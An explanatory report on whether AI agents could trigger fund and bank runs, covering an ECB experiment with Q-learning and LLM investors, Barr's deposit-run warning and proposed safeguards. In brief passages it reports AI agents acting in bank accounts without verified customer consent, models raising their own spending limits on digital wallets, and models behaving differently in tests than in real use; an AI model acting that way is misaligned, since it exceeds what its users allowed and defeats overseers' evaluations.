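The difference was much weaker in funds owned mainly by large institutions. An investor with a big stake bears much of the cost of its own exit, so it has more reason to stay. In the ECB paper's fund at θ = 0.6, for example, a single owner of all 30 active shares would get 36 by staying and 30 by leaving, and would not have to worry about other active investors leaving. If one company's AI assistant managed savings for many investors in the same fund, it could in principle act like that single owner. But an assistant that serves each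 client separately would have the same incentives as 30 separate investors.

Goldstein, Jiang and Ng found in *Investor Flows and Fragility in Corporate Bond Funds* (2017) that bad performance drove more money out of corporate bond funds than comparably good performance brought in. Equity funds usually show the reverse pattern. Outflows were especially sensitive to bad performance when the fund held illiquid assets or the bond market as a whole was illiquid.

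The best-documented recent episode came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Falato, Goldstein and Hortaçsu in *Financial Fragility in the COVID-19 Crisis* (2021), the average US corporate bond fund lost about 10% of its assets to redemptions in February and March 2020, compared with about 2% in the bond market turmoil of 2013. Funds with illiquid assets had the largest outflows, and the outflows began to reverse after the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds. Some of these redemptions were not a run in the theory's sense, since the economy had worsened and many people needed cash. The larger outflows from illiquid funds are better evidence than the total that investors' fear of one another's redemptions played a part.

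The runs in the ECB paper are much more extreme. When all 30 active investors leave, the fund loses 60% of its shares at once and has to sell 75% of its assets, partly because it gives up 1.25 of assets for each 1 of cash it raises. If the extra cost were 2%, which would be steep for most corporate bonds, the formula would put the no-redemption bound at 0.514, and a run would be possible only in a narrow band of fundamentals just above 0.5. The paper's default of 25% is closer to the cost of a forced sale of buildings or private loans than to that of selling ordinary bonds.

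The default in the second experiment is also unrealistic for most funds, since a fund that holds hundreds of bonds hardly ever loses everything. Suppose a bad outcome leaves investors with 0.9 instead of nothing, while the average payoff stays the same. At θ = 0.80, it would take 19 bad outcomes in a row to push a correct Q-learning estimate below the payoff from redeeming, compared with five in the original game. The hot stove effect would almost disappear in a fund this strong, although it could still matter in weaker ones.

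AI can also contribute to a run on a fund without making decisions, because many funds own shares and bonds issued by AI companies. ECB Vice President Boris Vujčić warned in November 2026 that these holdings could lose value if expectations about AI changed. According to EconoTimes, he said redemptions and forced sales could add to the pressure, especially in concentrated funds or funds that invest with borrowed money. This would be an ordinary run, with human investors withdrawing their money, and for now it seems more likely than one led by Q-learning programs.

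### Barr's warning about bank deposits

Software that moves money between bank accounts is the closest real case to the ECB paper's AI investors. It makes nearly the same choice, whether to leave money in or take it out, and some people already have assistants that could move their money this way.

On 16 November 2026, at a conference on AI in finance in Milan, Barr said that AI agents might speed up withdrawals when banks are under stress (Barr, 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). Customers once had to make each transfer themselves, but an agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money on its own. Barr said this could accelerate "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks' usual cash management to handle or for regulators to intervene (quoted in Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access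 Your Bank Account Without Permission*).

He also said major banks had found AI agents trying to take actions in customers' accounts, and that the banks could not verify whether the customers had agreed. This shows that agents are already reaching accounts, but it is not evidence that they move deposits in large amounts or all at once.

Three days before the speech, the Federal Reserve published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), their concerns included cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint. The 87% figure therefore doesn't show support for Barr's warning about deposit runs.

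### Better interest rates and fear of failure

Barr's two triggers, better rates and signs of trouble, work differently. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote about better rates in a September 2026 note titled "Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?". According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了* (2026), Slok pointed out that the average US current account pays 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay 3.3% to 5.0%. If every household used an agent such as Meta's assistant Muse to find the best return, banks could lose much of the cheap money they use to make loans.

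For a customer with $10,000, moving from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4.5% would raise the yearly interest from $10 to $450. This is a good reason to move even if the bank is safe and no one else leaves. Deposit insurance doesn't remove that reason, because it covers the deposit but not the interest the customer could have earned elsewhere.

Most of this money would stay in the banking system. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, argues that agents threaten banks' profits long before their deposits. If customers move their money from one bank to another, the second bank has more to lend. Banks can also keep customers by paying them more interest.

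But a bank that relies on inattentive customers may be unable to afford this. For example, a bank might have 100 in deposits and 5 of its own capital, all invested in five-year bonds that pay 2%. As long as depositors accept 0.1%, the bank receives 2.1 a year and pays out 0.1. If it has to pay 4.5% to keep them, it loses 2.4 a year, and its capital runs out in just over two years. If the depositors leave instead, the bank has to sell its bonds. At a market interest rate of 4.5%, the bonds are worth only about 93.5, which is less than the 100 it owes.

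The search for better rates can then turn into a run. Once enough customers have moved their money for higher interest, those with uninsured deposits have a reason to withdraw before the bank runs out of cash, even if they never cared about the rate. Agents could therefore start a run by seeking higher interest, without fear or any mistake in what they have learned.

### Why experts think such a run is unlikely

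Crosman (2026) reported in the trade newspaper American Banker that technical hurdles and depositor inertia make it unlikely that Muse or another AI agent will soon move all consumers' deposits out of their banks. The article, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, appeared on 1 October.

Access is the main technical hurdle. *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that US banks have been blocking outside agents from customer accounts, even when customers have given an agent their login details. Security is one reason. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity checks for software that acts as the customer. Banks that profit from cheap deposits also have a commercial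 reason to keep the agents out.

Even an agent with access can't always move money immediately. Many ordinary transfers between US banks go through in batches, and banks limit how much a consumer can send in a day. But these obstacles may not last, because the same banks are exploring controlled forms of access, and customers who want an agent to manage their savings could move to a bank that allows it.

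AI agents may already face lower hurdles with stablecoins. Charles reports that AI programs have made over 138 million transactions through a payment system run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on another company's digital wallets. These transactions are payments rather than redemptions, but an agent that can spend stablecoins without a person's approval could probably also sell them when it detects trouble. A run led by agents might therefore happen in stablecoins before it happens at a bank.

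Depositor inertia is clearly real, since an average rate of 0.1% could hardly last alongside accounts that pay 4.5% if people moved their money whenever they could earn more. But agents are designed to remove this inertia. A saver who would never compare rates every month only has to set up an agent once. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. Presumably, far fewer have let Muse manage their savings.

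The ECB paper's game shows how much inertia can matter. Of the 50 investors, 20 never leave. The table shows what the paper's formulas give if assistants make some of those 20 active, or if more investors are passive. The threshold is the one theory predicts when investors have very precise private signals.

| Active investors out of 50 | No-redemption bound | Threshold with private signals |
|---|---|---|
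| 20 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 30 (the paper's setting) | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 34 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 40 | None | 0.66 |

With 35 or more active investors, everyone redeeming is an equilibrium even in the strongest possible fund. This holds even if the new active investors are rational and nothing else about the fund changes. The predicted threshold rises much less, so strong funds would not necessarily start to fail. But the result suggests that AI could make runs more likely just by getting more people to pay attention.

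The experts' argument about consumers also has little bearing on large business deposits. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's review, and many of the depositors were companies. Customers withdrew over $40 billion in one day, and the bank expected requests for over $100 billion more the next day, together roughly four-fifths of its deposits. Companies' finance departments have more money at stake than households and more reason to automate cash management, so their software may matter more for bank runs than Muse does.

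### Biased learning, shared models and speed

Warnings about AI and runs often combine several dangers with different causes, and the ECB working paper is strong evidence about only one of them.

| Route to a run | What goes wrong | What the working paper tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biased learning | Bad luck teaches investors that staying pays less than it does | Directly, with Q-learning investors and default risk |
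| Shared models or data | Many investors make the same judgement or the same mistake at once | Only in part, with copies of one language model |
| Speed | Money leaves before the bank or the authorities can respond | Not at all, since everyone decides at the same moment |

Biased learning needs a system that keeps learning from its own results, and most chatbots don't update themselves after each piece of advice. A milder form could still arise in training, because companies adjust their models partly according to how users rate the answers. Someone who lost money after being told to stay in a fund is likely to complain, while someone who left may never check how well the fund did afterwards. A model trained on such ratings could learn to recommend leaving too often. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by training a model on ratings from simulated clients who behave this way.

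Barr raised the second danger, shared models, when discussing trading. According to EconoTimes, he said that if many traders used a few AI models trained on overlapping data, they could react to news in similar ways, and a single flaw or piece of manipulated information could affect them all.

The LLM investors in the ECB paper all use the same model, and in the version without private signals they also receive the same information. They still disagreed in the intermediate range, so using the same model does not guarantee the same decision. The danger is that a shared model could bias decisions in the same direction across thousands of accounts or funds at once. The paper does not rule this out, because it studies one fund at a time and has no comparison group of different models.

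Suppose that after bad news, a model leads either 20% or 60% of its users to redeem, with equal odds. If all investors use the same model, there is a 50% chance that more than half of them redeem. If they are spread evenly over ten models that vary independently, that chance falls to about 5%, although the average share redeeming is still 40%.

This protection depends on the models being independent. Ten models trained on the same texts and reading the same news could all lean towards redeeming at the same time. To measure this, researchers could repeat the ECB experiment with 30 copies of one model, then with a mix of models from different companies, and compare how much total redemptions vary across many funds and differently worded prompts.

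How quickly depositors act matters even if every one of them has already made a sensible decision to leave. If a bank needed six hours to arrange an emergency loan, and depositors who wanted to leave took three days on average to act and were equally likely to act in any hour, about 8% of them would have left before the loan was ready. With an average delay of 12 hours, 39% would have left, and with ten minutes, practically all of them. The loan could save the bank in the first case and come too late in the last, although the same people want to leave in all three.

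Simon Johnson, an economics professor, gave US lawmakers a shorter time than Barr did. He said deposits could leave in "seconds, not minutes" once agents spot a weakness, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. The software might decide that quickly, but payment systems and transfer limits would still determine how fast the money could move.

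Speed within a day matters much less for ordinary mutual funds, because everyone who redeems before the daily deadline gets the same price. An AI agent gains an advantage over a person only if it redeems a day earlier, before the fund's selling costs reduce the share price. The fear of runs that last minutes therefore applies mainly to banks and stablecoins.

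## Proposed safeguards against AI-driven runs

Anand and colleagues end their working paper by proposing that supervisors collect data on the types of AI that investors use, that markets have safeguards such as circuit breakers, and that investors learn about the limits of their AI tools. None of these proposals changes the basic incentive in the fund game, where investors who leave pass the cost of their exit on to those who stay. Funds already have tools that do, and according to the paper's formula, one of them would remove the reason to run. That tool would only partly help with Q-learning investors' avoidance of funds that have defaulted, because the avoidance comes from a fault in how they learn.

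### Reporting the type of AI

Under the first proposal, firms would tell supervisors which types of AI they use and how they trained them. Supervisors could then map the types across markets and adjust their stress tests. They would plan for everyone leaving if they found many Q-learning investors in funds that can default, and for partial withdrawals of uncertain size if they found many LLM investors. Reporting would not prevent these withdrawals, but it would help supervisors monitor AI. The ESRB's scientific committee puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first among the features that could worsen risks to the financial system.

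The experiments suggest that the type alone would tell a supervisor too little. Q-learning investors' behaviour also depended on their learning rate, and the survival of FRAIL's simulated bank depended on which language model played the depositors. A useful form would ask more specific questions:

- Does the system keep learning from its results once it is in use?
- How much weight does it give to the latest result?
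- Does it also learn from the returns of funds it has left?
- If it is a language model, which version is it, and who writes the prompt?

Even a good form would miss many of the investors who matter. EU law already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to notify their supervisor, who can ask for details of the strategy. But a household whose AI assistant redeems its fund shares is not an investment firm, and the fund may see only a combined order from a broker. The ECB article suggests that financial institutions find out whether and how their customers use AI, which would partly fill this gap. Fund managers might benefit most from knowing how many customers have automated their decisions, because a larger number of active investors makes stronger funds vulnerable to a run, whatever type of AI the investors use.

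### Teaching investors about their tools

Anand and colleagues worry about "vibe investing", in which people trust an AI tool without understanding how it works. They propose financial education that covers such tools, along with disclosure rules that make AI decisions more transparent. The ECB article also proposes adding questions about technology to the questionnaires required by the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), the EU's main law on investment services. Firms use these questionnaires to ask clients about their finances, knowledge, goals and tolerance for risk.

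Education could help with learned avoidance, since a client who knew that a program had stopped gathering evidence about a fund could overrule the program. However, savers are much more likely to use a chatbot than a Q-learning program.

Educating clients would do little to reduce the LLM investors' disagreement, because clients would still have to guess what others will do. Once a run has started, a well-informed client should join it.

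The MiFID questionnaire will also often miss clients who let an outside assistant place their orders, because firms must assess suitability when they give advice or manage a client's portfolio, but usually not when clients buy or sell ordinary fund shares on their own initiative. Where the questionnaire does apply, the most useful question may be whether software can place orders without the client's approval. Even if clients learned nothing from the question, the firm would learn something about how quickly its customers could leave.

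### Circuit breakers and trading halts

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too far. On US stock exchanges, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, which gives people time to check the news and find buyers. Anand and colleagues favour such safeguards because they don't depend on the type of AI. Falling prices trigger the halt whether the selling comes from investors who all act alike or from a group that splits unpredictably.

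A trading halt stops orders on an exchange, whereas investors in an ordinary mutual fund redeem their shares through the fund itself. Stopping the stock market for 15 minutes would not cancel that day's redemption requests, and a longer halt could make it harder for the fund to raise the cash to meet them. A halt would directly affect investors in exchange-traded funds, who mostly sell their shares to one another.

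Many of the assets that are hardest to sell don't trade on an exchange. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, warned that circuit breakers and kill switches (which shut down an automated system) may work less well in private or fragmented markets. Selling costs in those markets are likely to be high enough to make a run on a fund possible.

The fund experiments can't test a pause in redemptions because all the investors decide at the same moment, but the way they decide suggests what it would do. A Q-learning investor would return with the same values in its table and redeem again. An LLM investor would read the same prompt again and might answer differently, but with no better reason. A pause would help only if something changed in the meantime, such as the fund publishing new information or a central bank arranging a loan. It could also alarm investors, as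 news of heavy withdrawals may have alarmed FRAIL's depositors.

### Charging leavers the selling cost

Funds have four main tools of their own:

- **Swing pricing:** on days when many more people leave than join, the fund lowers its share price, so those who leave receive less.
- **Redemption fees:** the fund deducts a charge from each redemption and keeps the money for the remaining investors.
- **Notice periods:** investors must ask for their money some time before they receive it.
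- **Gates:** the fund limits how much it pays out in one period and postpones the rest.

A 2024 EU directive requires most funds that let investors redeem to choose at least two tools from a list that includes these four. Member states had to apply it from April 2026.

Swing pricing and redemption fees can make investors who leave a fund pay the cost of selling assets to redeem their shares. The fund in the paper must sell assets worth 1 + λ, or 1.25, to pay out 1. To charge the whole cost to the investor who leaves, the fund would pay out 1/(1 + λ), or 0.80. It would then sell assets worth exactly 1, which is that investor's own share.

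After W redemptions, the fund has N − W in assets for N − W remaining shares. The fraction in the payoff formula becomes (N − W)/(N − W), which is always 1, so staying pays 2 × θ however many others leave. For a fund at θ = 0.6, the payoffs change as follows:

| Others who redeem | Staying, no charge | Redeeming, no charge | Staying, full charge | Redeeming, full charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
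| 10 | 1.125 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

With the charge, redeeming is better only if 2 × θ is below 0.80, which means θ is below 0.4. Above that, staying is best whatever the other investors do. The charge therefore removes the strategic complementarity and the intermediate range. The new cutoff is also the best one for all 50 investors together.

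This should also end the LLM investors' disagreement, since optimists, pessimists and those who consider only the worst case would all have a reason to stay. In the experiments, the LLM investors agreed whenever one action was best regardless of what the others did. The result would hold even if AI assistants made all 50 investors active.

The fund wouldn't have to get the charge exactly right. If it paid leavers 0.90, halfway between the two cases, the intermediate range would run from 0.45 to about 0.54 instead of from 0.5 to 0.76, making it about a third as wide. The full charge is as high as 20% only because the paper assumes very high selling costs. A fund that has to sell 2% more assets than the cash it needs would charge about 2%.

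The formula leaves out two difficulties that real funds face. Funds have to estimate the selling cost in advance, and estimates are least reliable in a crisis. Many also lower the price only once withdrawals pass a threshold, which gives investors who expect trouble a reason to leave a day early, before the charge applies. An AI agent that watches the fund constantly would be well placed to do so.

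### Would a charge stop learned avoidance?

A charge would reduce the Q-learning investors' excessive redemptions without ending them. Each default would still lower an investor's estimate for staying, but the estimate would now have to fall below 0.80 before the investor left, instead of below 1. That would take a longer run of bad luck:

| θ | Defaults in a row, no charge | Odds | Defaults in a row, full charge | Odds |
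|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 in 6 | 4 | 1 in 39 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 6 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 7 | 1 in 78,000 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 1 in 88,000 | 8 | 1 in 3.9 million |

By this measure, a fund at 0.80 with the charge would be about as safe from learned avoidance as a fund at 0.85 without it. Weaker funds would still lose these investors often, but coming back would be easier. An investor that returned to an empty fund would receive the full 2 in a good round, instead of the 1.31 left after everyone else's selling costs, and one such payoff would usually be enough to keep it invested.

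The charge would also shift losses from the passive investors to those who leave by mistake. If all the active investors left at θ = 0.80, they would bear the whole loss, and the passive investors' average payoff would stay at 1.60 instead of falling to 1.00. The forced sales could still push down the prices of assets that other funds hold, an effect the model leaves out.

### Notice periods and gates

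Notice periods work mainly by giving the fund time to find better prices. If a notice period lowered λ from 0.25 to 0.05, the no-redemption bound would fall from 0.76 to 0.54. It also removes the advantage of speed, because an agent that decides in seconds waits as long as a person does. FRAIL's coalitions, which greatly reduced bank failures, had a similar rule that members needed three rounds to leave.

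A gate limits the losses that departing investors can impose on those who stay. Suppose the paper's fund pays at most ten investors per round, chosen at random from those who ask. Even if all 30 active investors ask to leave, 37.5 remains for 40 shares. Staying then pays 2 × θ × 0.9375, which is more than 1 whenever θ is above 0.53. A gate could remove most of the intermediate range of θ without charging investors to leave.

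However, a gate that managers can choose to use can cause the run it is meant to stop. In March 2020, US money market funds, which hold short-term debt, could suspend withdrawals once their most easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Investors left faster as funds approached that level, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission abolished these gates in 2023. AI agents could speed up such a run. A limit that always applies, such as the one in the example, gives them less reason to rush to withdraw, but it also restricts investors who need their money for ordinary reasons.

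Gates could help Q-learning investors learn what staying in the fund pays. When the fund postpones an investor's redemption request, the investor remains in the fund and observes that payoff. If its program counted the payoff as evidence about staying, the investor would get information that it normally stops receiving once it has learned to avoid staying.

### Changing how the programs learn

The most direct way to correct learned avoidance is to change the program. Anand and colleagues consider constant exploration unrealistic, and few clients would accept a program that sometimes sells their shares at random. But an investor could also learn how much it would earn by staying, either from the fund's published returns or by leaving 1% of its money in the fund. The second option is impossible in the game because each investor has only one share to keep or redeem.

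A program could also average all its past payoffs equally, so that rare losses count in proportion to how often they occur. After it had stayed 1,000 times at θ = 0.80, its estimate of the payoff would typically be within 0.03 of the correct 1.60. With the paper's learning rate of 0.1, the typical error is about 0.18.

An investor this accurate would be slow to react if the fund changed. Suppose the fund weakened after those 1,000 rounds and paid out only 40% of the time, while the investor still treated it as the same fund. The investor's average would take about 3,000 more rounds to fall below 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take about 14 rounds. A regulator who required slow learning would therefore protect good funds from unjustified redemptions but leave clients in bad ones for far too long. A better design would keep the long memory and use other evidence, such as the fund's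 accounts, to judge whether the fund's condition has changed.

Programs can also underestimate the risk of default. If a fund has a 1% chance of default per round, there is about a 60% chance that 50 rounds of training data contain no defaults, in which case the program would treat the fund as safe. Firms could add simulated defaults to the training data, but they would have to decide how often these should occur.

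### Testing agents in groups

The June 2025 draft proposed testing AI agents in groups. In the published version, Anand and colleagues call more broadly for "multi-agent alignment", arguing that agents can each pursue their own goals as intended and still produce a bad outcome together. This argument describes runs in the intermediate range well but fits the redemptions above the no-redemption bound less well, because there each Q-learning investor was failing at its own goal.

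The two failures therefore need different tests. Testing single agents with rare losses would reveal learned avoidance, which appeared even in a lone Q-learning investor. Single-agent tests would miss the LLM failure, because copies of the model disagreed only in a group.

A realistic group test would mix agents from different companies, let them act over several rounds and vary the wording of the prompts. To be 95% confident that runs occur in fewer than 1% of cases, a tester would need about 300 simulations with no runs. A firm could not easily do this alone because it would need its competitors' agents, so a supervisor or central bank is better placed to organise the test.

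Passing the test would not guarantee good behaviour. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, notes evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life. A new version of any model in the group could also make the test outdated.

### What officials proposed in 2026

The Bank of England has come closest to group testing. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee in January criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm". The Bank disagreed, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank told the committee it was already running simulations, and that the tests would focus on herding that could worsen market sell-offs.

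Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said at the ECB's annual forum on 30 June that the Bank is trying to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. It is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In Project Logos, they observe agents based on language models in a simulated market.

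Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Like other trading halts, these would not stop redemptions from a fund. A version that blocked only AI agents from redeeming would act as a gate for their clients, while other investors could still redeem. It would require funds to know which orders come from agents.

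Breeden also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. In the fund game, an agent that counted everyone's money equally would redeem only below θ = 0.4, as would a self-interested agent that had to pay the selling cost. Charging redeemers that cost is easier to enforce, however, because a firm has little reason to offer clients an agent that gives other investors' interests the same weight as the clients' own.

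The ECB speech *Where AI risks meet* is dated 1 October, the day Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB and chair of the ESRB, opened the ESRB's annual conference in Frankfurt (ESRB, 2026). The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports her warning that firms using similar models could react to shocks in the same way. Its account of her remarks also includes a survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI at least partial authority over investment recommendations or trades. Her most specific recommendations in that account concern cyberattacks. The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November with a Financial Stability Review article, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026).

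The ECB working paper has had little visible influence on this debate. Neither Breeden nor Adrian cited it, although both spoke at the ECB's forum eight weeks after its publication. The Brussels Times mentions research on simulated markets in its account of Lagarde's speech, but that research is about collusion and insider trading, not redemptions.

None of these speeches and articles created a binding rule for AI investors. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, began a consultation in June on sound practices for adopting AI, but its recommendations have no legal force. The FCA's chief executive said the same month that some areas would still need detailed rules, while in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore" (quoted in Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). The closest binding rule to the problem in the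 fund game is the EU's requirement that funds choose their own tools for handling redemptions. It predates the study and applies whether a person or a program decides to withdraw money.
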